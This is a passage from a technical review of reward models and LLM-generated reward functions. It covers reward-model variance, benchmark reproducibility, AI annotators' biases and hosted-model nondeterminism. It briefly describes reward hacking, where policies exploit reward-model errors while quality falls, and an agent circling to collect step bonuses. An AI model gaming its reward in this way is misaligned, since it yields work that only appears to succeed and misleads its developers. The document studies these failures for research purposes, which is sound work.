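Both models predict that annotators will choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and D over C 95 per cent of the time. Model 2's scores are 5 points higher than model 1's for both responses to the first prompt and 3 points lower for both responses to the second, so the variance of the difference within each prompt is 0. Because the difference changes between prompts, shifting each model's scores to a common average, as Stiennon and colleagues did with theirs, would not make the two sets match.

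These offsets do no harm in best-of-n selection, which only compares outputs to the same prompt. They do matter if a team discards every output below a fixed score, or if it combines several reward models by taking the lowest or middle score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the loss for each pair:

η ( r(x, A) + r(x, B) )²,

where η is a small positive number. The term pulls the two rewards towards a total of zero without changing the gap between them. In the example, both models would move towards 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Melikidze and colleagues use the same term for the group of small reward models that chooses which pairs to label, so that the spread of its scores reflects real uncertainty.

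Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report large disagreements between ten reward models trained on the same data. In each of four sets of RewardBench questions, the median variance of the score for the preferred response was above 3.8. Because that figure includes any offsets between the models' zero points, the researchers also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which is a more reliable measure of disagreement. They found that this variance was substantial too, so the models disagreed about more than the zero point.

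The ten models were also less independent than the paper's wording suggests. The researchers partly trained one reward model, froze its language model of roughly 2 billion weights, and added nine more output layers beside the first. They then trained only the ten output layers, which have 20,480 weights in total. Sharing the frozen language model removes most of the variation that a new seed would normally cause, so the experiment could understate the variation between ordinary reward models. It could also overstate that variation, because the layers trained for only half a pass through the data, and some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights. If trained to completion, they should make nearly the same predictions, because the Bradley–Terry loss for a single linear layer on fixed inputs has no separate local minima.

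Banerjee and colleagues also used the disagreement during reinforcement learning, by multiplying the penalty for straying from the original model by the variance of the score. They trained 80 policies from GPT-2 with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one, then scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. The average quality was about the same, but 29 per cent of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5 per cent of those trained with the new one. This difference may come from knowing where reward models disagree, or just from a stronger penalty, which would keep policies close to the original. With variances above 3, the new penalty was several times stronger on most outputs. A third group with a uniformly stronger penalty would have helped separate these explanations.

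### One reward model, three scores

Even a finished reward model can get different scores from the same benchmark program. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a case that a user brought to the RewardBench developers. The user had run one reward model on one dataset and changed only the batch size, which is the number of texts the program processes at once. The share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher was

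- 0.429 with a batch size of 1
- 0.476 with a batch size of 2
- 0.480 with a batch size of 3.

Batch size should affect only speed. The dataset has 985 pairs, so the verdict changed on at least 50 of them between the first run and the last. (All three scores are worse than guessing, probably because this is a "cost" model, which is meant to score harm and not helpfulness.)

The developers found several causes. A reward model of this kind reads a text as a series of tokens, or word pieces, and gives its score at a marker that ends the text. The position of that marker turned out to be fragile:

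- *Truncation.* The program shortens texts that exceed a length limit. For one model, it cut off the end marker as well, even though the settings asked for one, so there was no proper place to read the score.
- *Padding.* All texts in a batch must have the same length, so the program fills up the shorter ones with padding. The amount depends on which other texts are in the batch. Some models use the same token for padding and for the end of the text, so the program can read the score at the wrong position.

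Other errors concerned the format of the input and output. A chat template is the formatting that tells a model which words came from the user and which from the assistant. With the wrong template, the reward model scores text in a format it never saw in training. The output layer can also produce too many scores. The standard class in the Hugging Face library gives one score per category, and a reward model normally needs only one category. Many public reward models had more, which makes it unclear which score is the reward.

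A fault in the library made DeBERTa models give different scores to identical texts. When the developers ran one of these models on five copies of a text in one batch, it returned scores from −1.98 to −2.74 without any warning. A different model in the same test gave all five copies the same score, −1.1133. Rounding also adds a little noise in most modern language models, and calculating with more digits reduces it but doesn't remove it.

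The developers made two changes to their program. They turned truncation off and moved the padding to the start of each text, away from the end marker. They then tried several batch sizes:

| Reward model | Fixes | Lowest and highest score | Range in points | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, wrong template | no | 0.431–0.477 | 4.6 | −0.09 |
| Original model, wrong template | yes | 0.465–0.479 | 1.4 | −0.09 |
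| Original model, right template | yes | 0.452–0.461 | 0.9 | −0.16 |
| Older OpenAssistant model | yes | 0.590–0.600 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Stronger model, correct output layer | yes | 0.764–0.776 | 1.1 | 2.64 |

The fixes removed most of the variation for the original model. Correcting the template slightly lowered its accuracy, so the correct settings do not always give the best score.

The margin in the last column is the average score of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. The developers suspected that models with small margins are more sensitive to noise. This must be true for a single pair: an error of 0.02 can reverse the order of two responses that score 2.68 and 2.67, but not of two that score 4.20 and 1.60, and accuracy counts a reversal in full however small the gap. But the average margin is a poor guide to how often reversals happen, because that depends on how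 many pairs are nearly tied, and a model with a large average margin can still have a few dozen of those. After the fixes, the strongest model varied about as much as the others despite having by far the largest average margin.

Interconnects concludes that most accuracy scores of this kind have an unavoidable error of 1 to 3 per cent. Scoring error alone could therefore account for the 1.2-point gap between losses that Wang and colleagues found on the original RewardBench, or for their 0.3-point gap between ratings and preferences. Running every reward model through the same program with the same settings removes part of the error, but not the part that affects some models more than others.

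### Comparing datasets before the main training run

A team that has collected labels with two protocols may want to know which set is more useful before full training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposes three ways to compare such sets and tests them on four public datasets, with language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The first two need small trial runs, and the third needs no reward model.

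Shen and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training reward models on growing portions of four datasets. When the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, doubling the training data helped most with PKU-SafeRLHF, improving results by 2.4 to 4.7 per cent. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. In one comparison, training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, although HH-RLHF was the best of the four for reasoning questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that dataset publishers report how much results improve when a model is trained on the full dataset instead of the first 10 to 25 per cent.

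*Tolerance of wrong labels.* They also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. With 30 per cent of pairs swapped, the reward models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy. At the low end, a model whose best accuracy was 70 per cent would score about 55 per cent, where guessing would score 50. So they are being generous when they describe accuracy as unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

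Most of the models still performed well, and the Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If annotators choose A over B 80 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of the labels are then flipped at random, A still wins 62 per cent of the labels (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy stays the same even though the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to the penalty during reinforcement learning and leave more pairs close enough for numerical noise to reverse their order. Random flips are also less harmful than the errors of real annotators, who may all misread an instruction in the same way.

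*Similarity of the two responses.* The third method measures how close the two responses are in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues used a similar approach to find near-duplicate prompts. HH-RLHF contained many more pairs with nearly identical responses than UltraFeedback. Training on dissimilar pairs helped the smallest language model but made little difference to the larger ones.

Melikidze and colleagues looked at the difference in quality within each pair instead. They had 30 language models answer the same prompts and compared nine ways of selecting two answers for a language-model judge to label. They used each resulting dataset twice, once to train a reward model and once to fine-tune a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Six of the nine methods show the main results:

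| How the method selects two answers | Average quality gap (judge's scale of 1 to 5) | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 | Language model's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| The two that seem best (DTS) | 0.27 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| The two with the most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| The best and the worst (MaxMin) | 3.32 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| The likely largest gap (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
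| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Reward models generally learned more from pairs with a large quality gap and little from pairs of two good answers. However, InfoMax produced a good reward model from pairs that were close in quality, while DeltaQwen produced the worst one from pairs with clearer differences in quality. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's result to a lack of variety. Pair selection is part of the elicitation protocol, and here it changed the reward model's score by up to 24 points, far more than the choice of loss or seed did.

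When the researchers repeated DeltaUCB with five seeds, it gained an average of 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The gain in the main comparison was 33.9 points, about five standard deviations higher, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the seed.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

DeltaQwen gave the worst reward model in that comparison but the best language model. Across all nine selection methods, the rank correlation between reward model gains and language model gains is only about 0.18, or 0.68 without DeltaQwen. A dataset can therefore suit one use and not the other. The experiment did not test whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy, because its language models learned from the labels directly.

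There is a good reason to expect accuracy to be an imperfect guide. A benchmark uses stored responses, while a policy writes new ones and training moves it towards whatever scores highly, including the reward model's mistakes. A rare mistake costs little accuracy but can dominate training if the policy learns to produce it every time. Best-of-n selection carries less of this risk because it can't move far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n, it is at most

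log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for 16 outputs and 3.2 for 64. Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs went much further than their best-of-n runs, and in some of them quality fell while the learned reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model.

Benchmark results fit this explanation. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its questions gave larger best-of-n gains in coding and mathematics. *RewardBench 2* also found that accuracy strongly predicts best-of-n performance. For reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, it found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results.

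*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one policy against reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores broadly tracked the reward models' quality, but a higher score did not always lead to better answers on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot responses. The 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable and gave the best ArenaHard results. The larger model also raised the policy's score on a mathematics competition by about 3 per cent compared with the smaller one, but the choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding.

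*R-Align* (2026) provides the sharpest contrast. It compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each was used to train the same policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both cases. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, but with RRM-32B its performance on them collapsed. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore produce opposite results, but the comparison covers only two, and more seeds would be needed to learn how often training against each one ends in collapse.

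*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) attempted a more general measurement by ranking reward models on three benchmarks and comparing the rankings with the quality of the resulting outputs. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-n selection and between 0.03 and 0.37 for PPO, and its own benchmark had the highest correlation in both cases. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for rankings of six items without ties, so the comparison probably involved six reward models. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results do not establish that benchmarks fail to predict quality or that one of the three predicts it better than the others.

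Melikidze and colleagues found that a public reward model from Skywork had a higher RewardBench 2 score than the language-model judge they were considering. But when they used the reward model's scores as labels in early experiments, the fine-tuned models became much worse, so they kept the judge. RewardBench 2 advises teams that plan to use reinforcement learning to follow the top-scoring reward model's recipe within their own training process instead of downloading the model. This produces a new reward model with its own seed, so the published score is only an estimate of how well it will do.

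## Labels and reward functions produced by language models

Language models can take over two parts of reward learning. They can replace the annotators, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did for Bansal and colleagues, so that a team fits its reward model to the language model's answers. They can also write the reward function as a program, without any labels. Both approaches are much faster than asking people, but they make the reward depend on the wording of a prompt and, usually, on a model hosted by another company.

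### How an AI annotator works

A program prompts a language model with a task, the outputs to be judged and a standard for judging them. The standard may be a single instruction, a list of principles or a rubric (a set of criteria with points attached). The model writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and the program extracts a choice or a score from the text. Researchers then train a reward model on these labels or use the scores directly as rewards.

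Suppose a rubric for answers about a medicine gives 3 points for the correct dose, 2 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for staying under 100 words. Reply A gives only the dose, in under 100 words, and scores 4. Reply B gives the dose and says when to see a doctor, but runs over 100 words and scores 5. The team then changes the second criterion to "says when to see a doctor, if the question calls for it". If the AI annotator decides that the question does not call for it, B loses 2 points and the label switches to A, which now leads 4 to 3.

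Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe two earlier systems in which AI annotators also judge behaviour. LLM4PG turns the numerical record of an agent's behaviour into text and has a language model compare two such texts. RL-VLM-F gives images to a vision-language model and asks which image better matches a written goal.

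### Answer order and wording

GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes changed its choice when Bansal and colleagues swapped the two responses. A small addition to the Bradley–Terry model shows what this does to a reward:

P(first answer chosen) = σ( r(first) − r(second) + b ),

where b is the advantage of coming first. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's and b is also 1. The learned gap then depends on how the team arranges the answers:

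| Arrangement | Share of labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 88% | 2.0 |
| A always second | 50% | 0.0 |
| Both orders, all labels kept | 69% | 0.8 |
| Both orders, pair dropped if the choice changes | 88% | 2.0 |

Showing each pair in both orders keeps position from favouring either answer, but the learned reward gap is still wrong. Keeping every label makes the gap too small. Dropping the pairs on which the choice changes removes the position bias b completely but doubles the gap, because an answer now has to win in both orders to count. A team can avoid both errors by estimating b along with the rewards, much as Chen and colleagues adjusted human ratings for screen position. Always putting one system's answers first does the most harm, because the reward model may then learn to favour that system's style.

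The wording of the standard matters more for an AI annotator than for a group of people. In the earlier example, people split 60 to 40 over the meaning of "helpful", and the learned gap favoured the informative reply by only 0.41. A single AI annotator is likely to apply one reading to every pair. If it takes "helpful" to mean comforting, it will choose the comforting reply almost every time, and the gap will be large and in the opposite direction. More labels from the same prompt cannot correct this, but labelling a sample of pairs with several versions of the prompt shows how much the labels depend on the wording.

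The material in a prompt can matter as much as how the prompt describes the standard. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare agents driving in a racing video game. The model agreed with human judgements 74.1 per cent of the time when given both driving data and video, 71.5 per cent with the data alone, and 63.0 per cent with the video alone. The human judges had watched only the videos, so giving a model the same material as people does not guarantee similar judgements.

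### Checking an AI annotator against people

For this check, Ma and colleagues paired the agents within each of ten sets of five, which gave 100 pairs. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs, and every pair had at least two judges. They agreed with one another 78.5 per cent of the time, 4.4 points more than the AI annotator agreed with them. With 200 to 300 human labels, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

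Ma and colleagues suggest that the rate at which people agree with each other is an upper bound on how often the AI annotator can agree with them. As with the retest rate in the memory study, that is true only if people had firm opinions on some pairs and guessed on the rest. If they were equally reliable on every pair, a perfect judge would agree with them 88 per cent of the time, and this AI annotator would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

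An agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes an annotator makes. For example, two AI annotators might each label 100 pairs of replies in which the longer reply is better half the time. The first makes mistakes at random on 20 pairs and picks the longer reply 50 times. The second is always right when the longer reply is better, but wrongly picks the longer one in 20 of the other 50 pairs. Both agree with the correct labels 80 per cent of the time, but the second picks the longer reply 70 times, so a reward model trained on its labels will learn to reward length.

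Unstable human labels, like those in the memory study, further weaken the check. A team that validates against a single round of human labels can't tell an AI annotator's error from a human answer that would have been different on another day.

Adjusting the prompt until agreement improves can mean fitting noise. Suppose a team tests ten prompts on 250 labels each, and every prompt has a true agreement rate of 74 per cent. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 78 per cent on average. The team would report that its AI annotator agrees with people as often as people agree with one another, although no prompt was better than the rest. Testing the winning prompt on new labels would expose the mistake.

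### Reward functions written as code

Labels are unnecessary if a language model can write the reward function directly. Two systems from 2024, Eureka and Text2Reward, established this approach for simulated robots. It usually involves four steps:

1. *Generate.* The language model receives a description of the task and of the information available to the program, and writes one or more reward functions.
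2. *Train.* A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each function.
3. *Diagnose.* A program or a person examines how well the agents did and where they failed.
4. *Revise.* The language model receives the function and the diagnosis and writes a new version.

According to Cardenoso and Caarls, Eureka puts the simulator's source code into the prompt, generates reward functions in batches and builds each new batch from the best function in the last. It tracks each part of the reward during training to diagnose problems. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most tasks, but someone must supply a measure of success for ranking the candidates. Text2Reward also writes detailed reward code and relies on continuing human feedback to improve it.

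*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, by five independent researchers (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reports the most informative test of this loop. Most of its experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds in which the agent sees only the squares near it. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a harder task. The agent normally gets a reward only when it finishes the task, which random moves rarely achieve, so the language model has to add smaller rewards along the way.

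Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the first reward function, and an agent trained on it for 500 attempts at the task. If the agent succeeded in less than 95 per cent of attempts, a program sent the results back to Haiku with any warnings that applied. One warning appeared when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, a sign that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Another appeared when the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10 per cent, which suggested that the bonuses were too weak. After up to three revisions, a new agent trained on the final function for 3,000 attempts.

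The first warning addresses a common fault. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal about 5 per cent of the time. Another gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 26 steps gave more reward than opening the door. With this second function, the agent's success rate in the short trial was 29 per cent. It rose to 67 and then 78 per cent over the next two revisions, and the agent trained on the final function reached 99 per cent.

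### How much of the variation comes from the reward

Wang and colleagues separated two reasons why results differ between runs. If f is the reward function and J is the performance of an agent trained on it, then

Var[J] = Var_f( E[J | f] ) + E_f( Var[J | f] ).

The first term measures how much the average result varies between reward functions, and the second measures how much results vary between training runs on the same function. Revising the function can reduce the first but not the second.

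In the first estimate, the standard deviation of the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 was 47.5 percentage points across ten agents, each trained on a different reward function with the same seed. It was 0.3 points across ten agents trained on one of those functions with different seeds.

The first figure means that a function usually worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. The second needs more caution. The success rate covers an agent's last 100 attempts, and even an agent with a constant 90 per cent chance of success would vary by 3 points between samples of that size. A figure as low as 0.3 is therefore possible only if the chosen function made either success or failure almost certain with every seed. Results for a mediocre function might have depended much more on the seed.

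A crossed design reduces this dependence on a single function. Wang and colleagues trained agents with all 25 combinations of five functions and five seeds, then estimated the variance due to the function as

variance due to function = ( MS(function) − MS(residual) ) / 5.

MS(function) is five times the variance of the five functions' averages, and MS(residual) measures the variation that neither function nor seed explains on its own. The variance due to the seed was estimated in the same way, and negative estimates were set to zero. In the table, Reacher and Hopper are simulated robots, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

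| Task | Due to the reward function | Due to the seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey-8×8, the reward function was probably the main source of variation, although five functions are too few to measure its share precisely. The interval for KeyCorridor is so wide that it rules out very little. The large residual on KeyCorridor could mean that some functions work with one seed and fail with another. If so, it makes little sense to call a function good or bad without naming the seed.

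### How the controls changed the conclusion

On DoorKey-8×8, success rose from 2.3 per cent with no added reward to 58.3 per cent with Haiku's first reward function and 97.6 per cent after revision. On KeyCorridor, the corresponding figures were 11.7, 31.2 and 86.7 per cent. Extra training did not explain these gains, because agents without an added reward reached only 4.7 and 12.9 per cent when trained for 4,500 attempts, as many as the whole revision process used. On LavaGap, a short route past lava, success was lower with revised rewards (54.4 per cent) than with no added reward (64.4 per cent).

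The comparison between the first attempt and the revised function had a flaw. The revision prompt included a list of common mistakes to avoid, which the first prompt lacked, so the gain could have come from the list. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out, each with ten seeds:

| How Haiku produced the reward function | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, basic prompt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
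| Revision with results, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Revision with results and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| One attempt, full prompt | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| Revision, full prompt | 94.6% | 46.5% |
| Four-call population, full prompt | 98.4% | 61.7% |

Revision with only the numerical results did much worse, so asking for another attempt was not enough. But the list of mistakes recovered much of the loss even without the warnings, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant on either task. Most of the diagnostic system's apparent benefit may therefore have come from fixed advice that a team could include in the first prompt.

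The full prompt did this. It described every action and every piece of information available to the program, and it gave the same design advice at every stage. Haiku's first attempts then scored about 21 points higher on both tasks than with the basic prompt. Wang and colleagues compared these attempts with their revised versions, starting from the same function and using the same seeds, and added two larger models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

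| Model | Task | First attempt | Revised | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
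| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The closest was Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision improved the result for four seeds and changed nothing for the other six. If the signs of those four differences were random, a total difference this large in either direction would occur in 2 of 16 cases. This gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant even before correction. Multiplying it by six, the number of tests, gives the reported 0.75.

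These tests could easily have missed a real benefit. Judging from the interval for Haiku on KeyCorridor, a team would need more than 100 pairs of runs, not ten, to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point gain. Collecting that many would mainly take computing time, since all the model calls in this comparison cost an estimated $9.49.

The last control replaced diagnosis with selection. Haiku wrote two functions, the program kept the one that did better in a short trial, and Haiku wrote two new versions from the numerical results alone. The best of the four then received full training. This control used the same number of model calls and training attempts as the longest revision process. Its average was 3.8 points higher than that of diagnosis and revision on one task and 15.2 points higher on the other, though neither difference was significant.

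### Reruns within the same paper

Several of the other experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* repeated the standard procedure with fewer seeds, to provide a baseline for some change. Lined up against the headline results, these baselines show how well each one holds:

| Where the standard procedure appears | Seeds | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 10 | 98% | 87% |
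| Removing one warning at a time | 3 | 93% | 71% |
| Changing the reward cut-off | up to 5 | 94% | 53% |
| Changing the success cut-off | up to 5 | 95% | 35% |
| Changing the length of the trial | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| Removing event descriptions | 5 | 97% | 55% |

The DoorKey-8×8 result barely changed in the reruns. On KeyCorridor, every rerun scored below the headline figure of 87 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that these runs are not exact reproductions, but a user who tried the method on KeyCorridor would probably get a result closer to 50 per cent than 87.

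An accidental test showed how much success rates can vary by chance. The system included a warning about stalled progress that could appear only after 1,000 attempts, but the trials lasted 500. Removing the warning could not have affected the results, yet success on KeyCorridor fell from 71 to 18 per cent. Changing its threshold, which was equally irrelevant, appeared to raise success from 53 to 100 per cent. A team using only three to five seeds could have published either difference as a finding.

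A language model repaired faulty reward functions on DoorKey-8×8, and the repair worked in every set of reruns, so the original result still holds as a proof of concept. The controls did not support the broader claim that diagnosis and revision beat a well-informed first attempt or a simple selection among candidates. Wang and colleagues ran these controls themselves and reported them in the abstract. They limit their conclusions to tasks with clear intermediate steps and a reliable description of the agent's situation, and they make no claim about RLHF.

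In tests on Hopper, a simulated robot whose task has no moment of success, the program recorded a success rate of 0 however well the robot moved. The warning about bonuses therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Correcting the warning did not raise the score. The original procedure scored 525 and the corrected one 472, although the corrected one had a shorter final training run. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward for the same total number of attempts scored 882.

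### The best candidate and the typical one

Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove the need for a human-defined measure of success. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models devise the measures from a written description of the task, then use them to rank the candidate reward functions. They report that LEARN-Opt's best candidates matched or beat Eureka's, and that cheap models could produce candidates as good as those of larger ones. But they found that the average candidate failed and that finding a good one took several runs.

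If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate of one attempt | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 56% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 81% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

If a method fails nine times out of ten, a team that tries it ten times will usually have at least one success to report. A second team that runs it once will probably fail, even though both teams report their results truthfully.

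Wang and colleagues' data fit this formula closely. Haiku's first functions for DoorKey-8×8 mostly either worked or failed, and their average success rate was 58.3 per cent. If we treat that rate as the chance that a function works, the best of three should succeed 1 − 0.417³ = 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers generated three functions and kept the best performer in a short trial, agents succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time. Selection alone could make a mediocre generator appear reliable, without any diagnosis of what went wrong.

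Selecting the best candidate is legitimate if researchers report the resources used in the search and test the winner again. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate 16 reward functions per round and keep a pool of the best five. At the end, they train new agents on the top function with five seeds. These new runs guard against choosing a function that was lucky in its first trial, but the spread between them measures only how reliably agents learn from that one function. On a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, they report success of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, but this doesn't show how often a new search would find an equally good function.

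Repeating a whole search takes a lot of computing, but Ma and colleagues ran ten searches of each kind in the racing game. In their full system, a language model wrote ten reward functions per round and a filter kept five. They trained an agent on each of the five, GPT-4.1 chose the best agent, and one of the researchers wrote feedback on it. After four rounds, they compared the final agent with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

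| Version of the system | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, as in Text2Reward | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, but a language model writes the feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All three versions could support the claim that a language model's reward function outraced a champion-level agent, but only the full system reliably produced an agent that drove acceptably, and even that agent usually lost to GT Sophy. Without human feedback, the number of valid agents fell from 10 to 3. This drop is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test), so the feedback made a real difference. Without testing several functions per round, the number fell from 10 to 8, which could easily be chance (p = 0.47), so these counts do not establish that testing several functions helps. One member of the team gave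 all the feedback, so the experiment does not show whether another person's comments would have worked as well.

Researchers have also tried to discard bad functions before spending time on training. The filter in the racing study scored each new function by how often it agreed with GPT-4.1's earlier choices:

score = ( agreements − disagreements ) / all earlier choices.

Ma and colleagues later found that the score predicted results comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 choices. Each search collected 10 choices per round, so the filter could use at most 30, and they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

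Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, instead ask a language model for many reward functions and check how often each component recurs. They treat a component that appears in nearly all of them as reliable, and search longer for the right weight for a rare one. This saves training time when functions duplicate one another. But frequent repetition of a component shows only that the model tends to produce it, and it may still be wrong. As with Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, samples from the same source can share the same mistake.

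### Randomness and change in hosted models

AI annotators and reward-writing systems often use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and receive requests through an API. These models can return different answers to identical requests. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) sent 50 byte-identical requests for a program that models a puzzle with stacked blocks. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 programs were completely correct. These programs were world models, which predict the result of each action, rather than reward functions, but the task of turning a description into working code is similar. A team that had sent a single request would not have known whether its program was typical.

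Another appendix of the same paper reports 44 correct programs from 50 single requests for the same puzzle, or 88 per cent. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from 36 per cent, so something else probably differed, such as the prompt or the definition of a correct program.

This randomness also makes it hard to measure the effect of wording. When Six and colleagues replaced the description of the puzzle with a neutral sentence, 1 of 10 programs was completely correct, compared to 18 of 50 with the original description. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Removing the comments from the code template had a clearer effect. None of the 10 programs was completely correct, because the reward part returned its result in the wrong form, but 7 still predicted the movements of the blocks perfectly.

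Researchers often try to suppress randomness by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one. Many current models don't allow this. *PerfArena* (2026), a comparison of models that write code, requested temperature 0 wherever an API accepted the setting. The APIs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted it but ignored it, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only the default temperature for their reasoning models. Only Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash ran at 0. Leaving the temperature unset is no safer, because defaults differ between providers and may change over time, as *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) points out.

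Setting a model's temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), GPT-4.1's pass rates at temperature 0 had standard deviations of 1 to 4 percentage points over five runs. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities fluctuated for GPT-4.1 over two weeks of requests that contained only the letter "x". The result can depend on which processor handles a request and which other requests the provider processes in the same batch. For an AI annotator, small fluctuations will matter mostly when two outputs are almost equally good, because a tiny change can then reverse the label.

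Overall results can be stable even when individual answers vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task and got a success rate close to 96 per cent each time. For 33 of the 43 requirements, every run produced the same number of valid test cases, though the cases themselves could differ. Such a high success rate leaves little room for variation, so this is weak evidence that results would be as stable on a task where a model succeeds half the time.

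Changes to the model itself are a separate problem, because repeating a request many times on one day will not reveal them. Some changes are visible, as when a provider replaces or withdraws a model. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) fixed its plan in advance but could not use two of its intended models. OpenAI replaced its leading model on the day of the experiment, so the researchers ran the successor, and a host withdrew another model before they could use it.

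Silent changes are harder to detect, since a single different answer could be due to randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* therefore treats the probabilities from each date as a sample and tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. A team with an AI annotator could similarly compare repeated labels for the same items. If 3 per cent of labels differ between two batches sent on the same afternoon, and 8 per cent differ between batches sent six months apart, the model or its settings have probably changed.

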